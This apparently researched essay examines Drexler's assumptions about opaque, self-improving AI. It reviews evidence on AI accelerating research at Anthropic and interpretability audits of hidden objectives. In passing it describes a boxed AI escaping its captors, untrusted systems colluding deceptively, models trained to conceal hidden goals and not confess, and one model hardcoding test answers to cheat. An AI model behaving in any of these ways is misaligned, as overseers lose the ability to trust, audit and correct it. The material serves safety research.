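# Safety analysis for AI that is opaque and can build better AI

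## The situation assumed: AI that no one can read and that can build better AI

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Part of it concerns systems that would outperform the people in charge of them. Whether a safety method would work on such a system depends heavily on what one supposes about the system: whether anyone can inspect it, how quickly it improves, how many people want to use it. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, wrote his suppositions down first and only then looked for methods. He called them the "reference problem-situation", meaning a fixed set of assumptions under which people can compare safety strategies. There are four:

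1. AI technology has reached the threshold of rapid, open-ended, recursive improvement. AI systems can build AI systems more intelligent than themselves.
2. The superintelligent systems that emerge are effectively opaque, in their content and in their mechanisms.
3. Continuing pressure to apply AI ensures that people will exploit superintelligence widely.
4. Nobody has a fully adequate solution to the problems of superintelligent agents ready to put into practice.

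K. Eric Drexler became known for his work on atomically precise manufacturing, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Eric Drexler*, and later researched AI risk. He says he has been concerned about AI since around 1977.

### Where the assumptions come from

The idea of AI that builds better AI is much older than the other three. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked as a statistician on Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. He thought the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

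Good developed the idea into an argument a few years later. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which most writers date to 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good opened the article by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also wrote that it would be the last invention anyone need make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that people who quote him often drop.

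Good's definition is stricter than his argument requires. The argument needs only a machine that is better than people at designing machines, even if it is no better than them at politics, persuasion or biology. Drexler's proposal depends on this distinction between being better at designing machines and being better at everything.

Drexler's early idea was to confine superhuman machines, examine what they produced and use the results. In *Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) argued that this was hopeless. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their house, with masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Sooner or later, the captives would find some advice to give their masters that also happened to set them free. Around 1990, Drexler had outlined strategies for managing untrustworthy AI systems to Marvin Minsky, a founder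 of AI research who chaired his doctoral committee. Minsky told him to write it up, but Drexler says he procrastinated.

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, brought the subject to a wide audience. Bostrom, the founding director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defined superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. He suggested that adequate ways of controlling it might come late. On 4 December 2014, Drexler gave a talk at the institute about what to do in that case. Anders Sandberg, a researcher there, proposed a short written summary, and the April 2015 report followed.

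### What each condition adds

Recursive improvement is a process in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. This could be one system rewriting itself or a chain of separate systems, each building all or most of its successor. Drexler calls an AI technology "strongly improving" when its systems can build systems more intelligent than themselves.

How fast such a process runs is a separate matter. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's 2014 summary of Bostrom's chapter on the question, gives his model:

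rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. At first, people supply most of the optimization power. Bostrom calls the point at which the system itself supplies most of it the "crossover". If optimization power grows in proportion to the system's intelligence after the crossover and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two increases cancel and intelligence grows linearly.

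The same summary gives an example of a real feedback loop that hardly matters. Say Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working time searching. Google then saves 0.05% of its working time, and its next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. The summary's writer doubted Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff for roughly this reason, because a project can attract rising investment without coming close to generating most of its own useful inputs. The words "rapid" and "open-ended" are therefore important in Drexler's condition, which AI that helps somewhat with AI research does not meet. Drexler assumes, without arguing for it, that AI will meet this condition.

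Recursive improvement would be much less frightening if people could examine each successor and reject the bad ones. Opacity prevents this, because people cannot reliably read an opaque system's knowledge, goals and mechanisms from its internals. Drexler's example was the deep learning of his day, in which a compact specification and gigabytes of training data yield megabytes of numbers. People can study the specification, but they cannot read the numbers, which hold what the system learned. The problem compounds when one opaque system builds the next. Drexler calls opacity a "conservative hypothesis", meaning that he assumes it out of caution and does not predict that research on reading AI systems will fail.

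The pressure to apply AI rules out leaving the technology alone. Drexler points to the momentum of competitive research and to the potential gains in profit, scientific knowledge, material wealth, health and "perhaps even genuine security". He had long reasoned this way. *Engines of Creation, Doubleday, New York, 1986*, Foresight International's review of his book on nanotechnology, reports the view that competition drives technology forward, that people cannot slow the pace of change, and that they should cultivate foresight. Bostrom took a similar view in 2014. In an interview with Miles, in *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, he called postponement the sensible course for a sane and well-coordinated humanity, but added that "we do not have the ability to pause".

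Drexler's wording here is stronger than his argument. He states the condition as pressure *ensuring* wide use, but he argues only that it would be unwise to assume superintelligence will go unused. That is enough to justify preparing for wide use, and a reader can accept it and still think delay is worth pursuing.

Drexler's last condition is that no fully adequate answer to the dangers of strong agency is ready. The condition still holds if a method works in theory but nobody can yet implement it. A strong agent has broad knowledge of the world and long-range goals, and it plans and acts on them. It can be dangerous even if its goals aren't hostile. Minsky once remarked to Drexler that a machine trying to play perfect chess might, as a subgoal, convert the resources of the universe into computers.

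Strong agency has no sharp boundary, as Drexler acknowledges. Working out how to achieve a goal is a continuum that includes both circuit design and strategic planning. Drexler lists where a low-risk tool becomes a high-risk agent as an open question, so anyone who applies the framework has to judge where on that continuum a given system falls.

### Why fix the hard case

People who disagree about a safety strategy often disagree about the assumptions behind it, such as whether researchers will soon be able to read AI systems. Setting the same assumptions for everyone removes this confusion. Assuming difficult conditions also makes the analysis more widely useful, because a strategy that works without readable systems, restraint in their use or a finished theory of control will still work if one of these becomes available. Drexler notes that his strategies also apply in less challenging circumstances.

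This seems right for opacity, pressure and the missing solution. It is less clear for recursive improvement, which is useful as well as dangerous. Drexler's central technique has AI build the most compact system that can still learn and improve. Where AI can't yet build better AI, the danger is smaller, but the technique lacks the capability it depends on. Carefully restricting what a system knows may also be wasted effort if someone can simply look inside and check.

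*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) assumes neither that general AI will arrive nor that future systems must become autonomous or seek power. It breaks each route to catastrophe into steps and requires a separate argument for each one. This approach is better than Drexler's for working out how a catastrophe could happen and where to block it, but Drexler's is better for testing whether a particular safeguard survives bad conditions. Drexler's approach assigns no probability to those conditions, and someone who thinks them unlikely can still use it.

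### Learning capacity and competence

Good defined his machine by what it can already do. Drexler thinks this definition conflates learning capacity, the ability to acquire skills, with competence, the skills already acquired, and that a safety analysis has to separate them. Infants have very little competence, but people call them intelligent because of how they learn.

When Drexler calls a system superintelligent, he may mean that it learns at a superhuman level, or that it has learned superhuman skills. The word alone doesn't imply any particular competence, so a superintelligent learner might know no human language and no chemistry.

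Drexler describes infants as starting with strong expectations about the abstract structure of language and very weak ones about any particular grammar or vocabulary. So even a bare learner has whatever general structure makes learning possible.

The distinction matters because strong agency, as defined above, requires broad knowledge of the world, which is a kind of competence. If a system can have the capacity to learn without having that knowledge, then people who control what it learns have some control over what kind of system they get. This would be true even of an opaque system, because they could limit its knowledge without reading how the system represents it.

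### What transitional measures would buy

Drexler proposes transitional measures meant to lower risk until a fuller solution exists. He does not claim to solve the problem of strong agency, but he expects three benefits from these measures.

They could give researchers more time to study long-term control. Under Drexler's own conditions, this time has to come from people using superintelligence in a safer form, not from their leaving it unused. If the safer form costs much more or arrives much later, the competitive pressure he describes will push people towards the risky one. He lists minimizing the cost and delay of safeguards among the topics for research.

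They could also allow experiments with working AI technologies, which may behave in surprising ways. Drexler described the control research of 2015 as abstract and long-term, with few implications that developers could act on, so practical experience would have been very useful.

The benefit he calls perhaps crucial is that people might use superintelligent problem-solving to work out how to manage superintelligence. Good expressed an early version of this hope when he wrote of a machine docile enough to explain its own control. But if people can't trust a system, they may not be able to trust its advice on managing it either. *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety* gives a version of this objection, that several such systems might collude against humans, along with Drexler's reply that there are strategies to prevent deceptive collusion. In the 2015 report, he only asks whether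 people could set untrusted systems against one another to get trustworthy answers.

Even if that works, the help may come too late for some challenges. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that some will arrive before aligned superintelligence does. Some remedies, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand.

### Two paths from the same starting point

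Drexler compares two ways in which development might go once AI can build better AI.

| Path to unsafe agents | Path to low-risk tools |
|---|---|
| Recursive improvement runs open-ended and unguided | Developers measure recursive improvement and can repeat it |
| A superintelligent system emerges | The process yields superintelligent learners with minimal content |
| The system gains broad knowledge of the world | People tutor systems in specialised knowledge |
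| It develops explicit, long-range goals | These systems explore solutions to the problems people give them |
| It develops plans for action on a global scope | They compute with the resources people assign |
| It finds effective means and carries out its plans | They finish a task by delivering an answer |

Both columns include superintelligence. The low-risk path keeps the problem-solving but drops breadth of knowledge, independent goals and freedom of action. Drexler stresses that its first step is close to ordinary research practice. Developers already save a system's state and record the steps that led to an interesting result, so they can go back to an earlier point and try something different. It is uncertain how much useful work the right-hand column allows. The Future of Humanity Institute called the range of safe applications an open question when it announced the report.

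After this comparison, Drexler adds, almost in passing, the assumption that AI will gain the capacity for recursive improvement before it poses a risk from strong agency on the way to dangerous superintelligence. If it doesn't, he assumes developers can bring about that order by returning to an early, harmless saved state and redeveloping the capacity along a different route. Either way, he says, they can apply their controls in a "non-adversarial context".

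Much of the analysis depends on whether the system doing the improving is already working against the people who run it. The four conditions describe a technology that is powerful, unreadable, in demand and unsolved, but they don't settle this question. If the system is working against them, it might shape its successors to suit its own plans, and opacity would make that hard to notice. Vinge's prisoner defeats his masters because he already wants to get out. Drexler assumes that developers can do the decisive work before any system has such plans, or can go back to a point where none did.

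## Judging whether AI can build more capable AI

Drexler assumed that AI can build better AI. Anyone deciding whether his framework fits the AI of late 2026 needs a way to test that assumption. The evidence people cite is confusing because it bears on three different claims. The first is that AI does part of the work of building AI, the second is that its help speeds up AI progress, and the third, by far the strongest, is that AI can produce a better successor without human direction.

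People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the next. Suppose programming takes up 30% of a research team's time, and AI takes over 80% of the programming. The team saves 24% of its time and works about 1.3 times as fast. But the models may not improve any faster if the researchers spend the saved time waiting for experiments to finish on the same chips. Autonomy doesn't imply speed either. A system could work entirely by itself and still take a decade to build each slightly better successor.

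### Where people draw the line

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" for more than one of these claims. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the policy institute RAND, uses it for AI systems contributing to their own improvement. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, reserves it for a system that develops its own successor without human intervention. A company could therefore clearly meet RAND's definition while still being far from meeting the newspaper's.

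The newsletter Hyperdimensional proposed two terms in November 2026 to separate these cases. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. For example, Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor autonomously. As far as the newsletter's author knows, this has never happened. The author works at OpenAI, a direct competitor of the company that most of the evidence below concerns, and writes the newsletter in a personal capacity.

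Drexler's condition falls between the two. Weak recursion is too little, since railways carry rails but don't build railways. Strong recursion is more than he asks for, because he requires AI to do the building but doesn't specify who chooses the goal. RAND's wording is more useful here than a single line between weak and strong. Sarma and colleagues name two things that no disclosed system does, setting its own research agenda and designing its own successors, and Drexler's condition requires only the second.

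### The arithmetic of a loop

Whether improvement is open-ended depends on how much each round of it adds to the next. Call this number r, the gain from one round divided by the gain from the round before. If the first round adds 10 points on some scale of capability, the total after n rounds (for any r other than 1) is

10 + 10r + 10r² + … + 10rⁿ⁻¹ = 10(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

When r is below 1, the total approaches 10/(1 − r) and never passes it. When r is 1, every round adds another 10 points, so the total grows without limit. When r is above 1, each round adds more than the one before.

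| r | Total after 3 rounds | Total after 10 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 27.1 | 65.1 | 100 |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | none |
| 1.1 | 33.1 | 159.4 | none |

When r is near 1, small changes in it have a large effect. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the limit, from 100 to 200. Yet the early rounds look much the same whether r is 0.9 or 1.1, and a test that is off by a few points can't distinguish them. The difference is obvious by the tenth round, but that may be too late to be useful.

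The formula also leaves out time. If r is 1 and every round takes a year, capability rises by 10 points a year forever, which is open-ended but not rapid. If r is 0.9, the first round takes a year, and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the whole 100 points arrive within two years. In Drexler's condition, "open-ended" depends on r, while "rapid" also depends on how long the rounds take. A loop with a limit can still be dangerous if the limit is high and is reached quickly.

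The value of r read off a chart also depends on the chart's scale. With r at 0.9, a loop that gains 10 points in its first round gains 9 in the second and 8.1 in the third. On a scale where capability doubles with every 10 points, the same loop goes from 1 to 2, then 3.7, then 6.5, so its gains grow each round. It still has a limit on this scale, at 1,024, but nobody could guess that from the first three rounds.

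Economists have started to model whether AI could speed up AI research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced a paper on this question in July 2026, writing for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

### Why spending hides r

Suppose a company's models gain 10 points in one round and 12 in the next, but 5 of those 12 points came from buying more chips. The second gain at constant spending was 7 points, so r is 0.7 rather than the 1.2 calculated from the total gains, and the loop will fade once spending levels off.

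Outsiders can't separate the effect of spending from AI's own contribution, and the spending is very large. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases in a filing of 10 November. Substantially all of it relates to computing power ("compute") and infrastructure, and much of it extends through 2045. Even a clean split would miss how spending and AI's contribution reinforce each other, since better models bring in revenue that pays for chips.

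AI progress has sped up before for reasons that don't require AI to build better AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, examined four measures of capability. Three were best fitted by two separate straight lines, one for "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and one for all other models. The reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no sign of acceleration. Developers had made several changes within the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and more inference compute, the computing power used to run a model after training. Epoch could not cleanly separate the effects of these changes.

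### How much of the work AI does

The easiest claim to support is that AI does part of the work. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. Sarma and colleagues note that several leading developers say AI generates most of their new code. These figures come from the companies themselves, but they all support the claim.

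Estimating research output from code output requires assumptions. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He argued that if each line is as good and as concise as the old code, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. That assumption is doubtful because AI can easily write more lines than a job needs. Kwa acknowledges the limits of his analysis. Others at METR disagree with him, and Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did.

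Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers research as well as code. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure would be too high if Claude overrates its own work. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. The record is short for a projection that far ahead, but the blogger thezvi quotes it approvingly in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

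### Asking the staff

One way to judge whether AI speeds up research is to ask the researchers. In February, the median estimate among Anthropic's researchers was that the model Claude Opus 4.6 doubled their normal productivity, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. The average estimate for its successor, Mythos Preview, was a fourfold increase. By October, staff using the best internal model estimated an increase of around twelvefold, The Indian Express reports.

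There are good reasons to discount these numbers. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, found that the company's staff survey offered little evidence about the level of risk. The survey had a small sample, coarse questions and problematic framing, and METR's earlier research had found that people answer such questions badly. Todd cites a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. The October figure came from informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated those polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster to the same degree.

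Controlled trials are probably biased the other way. In a trial by METR (2026), developers could use AI on some tasks and had to do others without it. One developer admitted to holding back tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty, for fear of having to do them without AI. The tasks on which AI saved the most time were therefore the least likely to enter the trial.

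### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence on speed so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews, and saw headcount, training compute, internal surveys, records of efficiency gains, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR takes no payment for such work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

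METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged, as quoted by thezvi, that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

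The result depends a good deal on which models the analysis includes. Anthropic's own technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model gave 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR said this gap could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than their rivals. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the doubling comes from that error.

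METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, though compute kept growing and may still account for much of the underlying progress. It guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that basis, AI contributes 0.72 of the 0.9 increase in pace. Without AI, the pace would have been about 1.18 times the old one instead of 1.9 times, so AI makes progress roughly 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That is a large effect, but it is smaller than the headline figure and far smaller than the twelvefold gain that staff reported.

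METR listed reasons why its result might be wrong in either direction. The index favours tasks that a computer can grade, and Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is concerned the speed-up may not extend to "messy" tasks. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. However, automating more research tasks could speed up progress further. METR's surprise at the result should also carry some weight. According to thezvi, its team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

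The more serious weakness is that outsiders can't check most of the work. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would help others go faster. Thezvi thinks METR is hinting that the redacted material makes a stronger case. METR's own description gives less support for that reading, since METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and left researchers on both sides uncertain.

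### Has Anthropic crossed its own line?

Anthropic has a formal threshold for AI speeding up AI research, which it calls dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the July 2026 version of the policy. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and when the cause is plausibly AI automating research rather than growth in compute or other inputs. In early November, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" this definition in its amended S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public.

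Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met the threshold. She works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version. The threshold of 2 is well within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the data don't show whether Anthropic has met it. By the arithmetic above, AI's effect is less than a doubling, but the policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause.

An earlier disagreement between Anthropic and METR was partly about wording. Anthropic's public risk report for August said AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just under 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be above 2, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July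 models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as KSL reports in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The S-1 statement is weaker evidence than it looks. A company preparing to sell shares has good reason to list anything that might later hurt investors, and the original filing already warned that AI-assisted research might make capabilities advance faster than safety work, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. The company also has a reason to promote recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", which Thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads as the core of the business plan offered to investors.

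### The sceptics, and who directs the work

David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both speaking for themselves, were among those who doubted METR's results. Hyperdimensional summarises the doubters' complaints as being that the public report lacks empirical rigour, largely because of the redactions, and that Anthropic's capabilities seem to be growing because its spending on compute is growing even faster. It adds that METR ruled out only training compute as an explanation. Anthropic's programming, experiment design and data analysis run on inference compute, which every leading developer has expanded enormously since METR's baseline period.

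The point about inference compute seems correct, but it doesn't show that AI is failing to speed up research. Inference compute is an expense of using AI researchers, much as salaries are an expense of using human ones. The point does change the forecast. If each further gain requires spending much more on running AI, then r depends on how much money the company can raise, and the loop stops when the money runs out.

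The sceptics have a stronger case on whether AI can direct research. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and Hyperdimensional asks who specifies them. The answer appears to be people. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. McCandlish, summarising METR's conclusions, said that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance deep learning, which implies that it doesn't have one now.

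Human direction doesn't remove every risk, however. Sarma and colleagues note that AI research agents already have insider access to a developer's most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who compromised one could subtly influence future systems. So long before any AI runs the whole process, an unreliable assistant could undermine Drexler's assumption that developers can do the decisive work in a non-adversarial setting.

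### What would settle the rest

As of November 2026, AI clearly does a large part of the work of building AI, at least at Anthropic. It probably also speeds up progress there, by anywhere from a modest amount to threefold. There is less public evidence about other companies. Nobody has shown that an AI system can do most of the work of building a better one, even with people choosing the goal, so the central part of Drexler's condition remains unmet on the public record.

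Whether the process is open-ended is unknown. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Cotra writes in the subtitle that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds", and whether it compounds depends on r. A company whose AI tools doubled its pace once and then stopped becoming more useful would look much the same over that year as a company at the start of an explosion.

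To measure r, a developer would have to keep its resources constant. It could run several successive rounds of improvement with the same staff, the same time and the same compute for training, experiments and AI assistants, then compare the gains. If the first round added 10 points, the third would add 8.1 with r at 0.9 and 12.1 with r at 1.1, so the test would need to be accurate to within a point or two. It should include messy tasks as well as ones a computer can grade. Comparing the results with those of a second team that uses an older assistant would show how much of each gain came from better AI. The developer would need to assign the tasks itself, so that nobody could hold back the ones where AI helps most. Using small models would make the test affordable, but their r might differ from that of large models.

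To test whether an AI system can build its own successor, people would set the budget and the measure of success and leave the rest to the system. The developer would record every human intervention and then compare the two systems on tasks new to both. If the successor did better and had been built with few interventions, Drexler's condition would hold in the sense his argument requires, even without strong recursion.

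A competitive company is unlikely to freeze its resources for long. An easier substitute would be to publish three measures that, according to Sarma and colleagues, nobody systematically reports: how much of the research AI does, how much compute goes to experiments directed by AI, and how much of the improvement came from AI's ideas. The last is the most directly relevant to r. It is also close to what Anthropic declined to make public, so outside evaluators with access to internal data may be the first able to check it.

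## Judging how much of an AI system can be understood

Drexler's second condition is that superintelligent systems will be opaque. Nobody can check this on a superintelligence, so an analyst has to judge it from current systems and whether they are getting easier or harder to understand. A system can be opaque in four ways: people may be unable to find out what knowledge it contains, how it computes its answers, what its goals are, or how its developers made it. A company can keep complete records of how it trained a model and still be unable to say what the model learned. An auditor might establish that a model contains some knowledge of chemistry without finding out what the model would use it for.

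### Why training produces opacity

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a huge collection of numbers called weights. People can read the training code. It measures how badly the network does on some examples, then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in the weight)

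The code repeats this step an enormous number of times. The error depends only on the network's outputs, so the rule doesn't favour weights that people can interpret. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and the right answer is always six times the input. Weights of 2 and 3 give no error, and neither do 0.5 and 12, or −1 and −6. In a large network, far more combinations work about equally well, and no programmer chooses which one training produces.

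In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes AI as "grown more than designed". He compares studying it to neuroscience because researchers can find small mechanisms inside a model but can't fully describe what the whole model does. He says that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise OpenAI, and that these results get harder to interpret as systems become more capable. OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of generalisation, which is how a model applies what it learned to situations unlike its training. Pachocki doubts that people can develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

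AI researchers have a large advantage over neuroscientists. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* points out that they have complete access to a model's weights and to its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. They can also rerun a model from exactly the same state with one thing changed, which nobody can do with a brain. Goodfire is an interpretability company and has an interest in optimism, but it is right that all the data are available. Researchers lack a way to interpret them.

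### What the system knows

To test whether people can read a system's knowledge, a developer could choose some facts that were in the training data and some that weren't. An auditor with access to the model's internals but not the training records would then have to work out which facts the model knows. Questioning the model is a weaker test because, although a correct answer shows that the model knows a fact, it may answer wrongly or refuse even when it knows.

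The most informative recent work on this is by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They studied Anthropic's Claude models with a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a series of layers. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the model's final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. They averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

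J = average of (change in final-layer activation / change in activation at this layer)

Multiplying an activation by J, then applying the model's usual last step, gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Averaging over many prompts separates this general tendency from the activation's effect in any single context.

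In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to silently work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting. The output contained no arithmetic, but the J-lens gave "arithmetic" in early layers, then "nine", then "seven". In another, they asked the model to think of a sport, and the lens gave "Soccer". When they swapped that part of the activation for the "Rugby" equivalent, the model answered "Rugby", so the lens had detected something that helped cause the answer. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example on an open model, so people outside Anthropic can use the method too.

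The lens covers only a small part of what happens inside the model. About 25 of its word directions are typically active at once, and they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. This small part matters a lot for what the model can report. When the researchers split the activation pattern for a concept, the part visible to the lens held only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. Variance measures the size of a signal rather than its importance, so the 10% figure does not estimate how much of the model's behaviour people understand.

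A model can also use information that never appears in the lens. Claude correctly continued a passage that called for a past-tense verb, but "past" showed up in the readings only when the researchers asked about the timing of the events. The lens is limited to concepts that fit in a single token, and it gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers. It can therefore show that a concept is active while the model processes a particular text, but not that the model lacks a piece of knowledge.

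### How it computes its answers

Someone who understands how a system produces an answer should be able to predict how changing the input would change the answer. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used this idea to test interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They had models answer many prompts 30 times each. An AI investigator then picked out unexpected behaviour and edited the prompt to find what caused it. In 26 of 30 responses, for example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers a short program would return. It had been misled by the names of two of the program's parameters, "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

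The researchers then showed another AI model the original exchange and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some trials it could also use one of three tools that read activations. One was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into separate features, and the other two described activations in ordinary language. None of the tools improved its predictions. This held for two target models and three families of predictor, and an overnight automated search for better ways to use the tools didn't help. The tools usually picked up both the edited concept and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. One tool explicitly named the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

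This is the closest thing to a 2026 estimate of how much of a model's behaviour interpretability explains, and on this test the tools explained nothing beyond what the text already shows. The result may not generalise, because the J-lens was not among the tools, both main target models were small compared with leading systems, and the researchers excluded methods that alter activations. They also point out that anyone with access to a model can run the edited prompt. That is a good substitute for understanding when the behaviour is a coding error, but running an experiment to see what a system would do with real power could itself be dangerous.

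Karvonen and colleagues had more success training models to predict their own behaviour, and the improvement carried over to kinds of cases the training hadn't covered. But this method relies on the system's own answers, so it is least useful when the worry is that the system is dishonest.

### What it is aiming at

Researchers test whether people can identify a system's aims by training a hidden aim into it and asking auditors to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from the process that graded it, and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of auditors found the objective without having been told about the training. The result was promising, but it came from a single model.

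Sheshadri and colleagues extended the idea to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and the researchers counted an attempt as a success if any of the investigator's ten guesses was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation. The best tool, a second AI that wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model.

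Tools that read or altered activations did less well, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the target. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly not to confess, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. The investigator sometimes had good evidence and failed to use it. One model was cheating on programming problems by writing the test answers into its code. A tool found features related to the format of such problems, but the investigator asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a more capable one might do better with the same tools.

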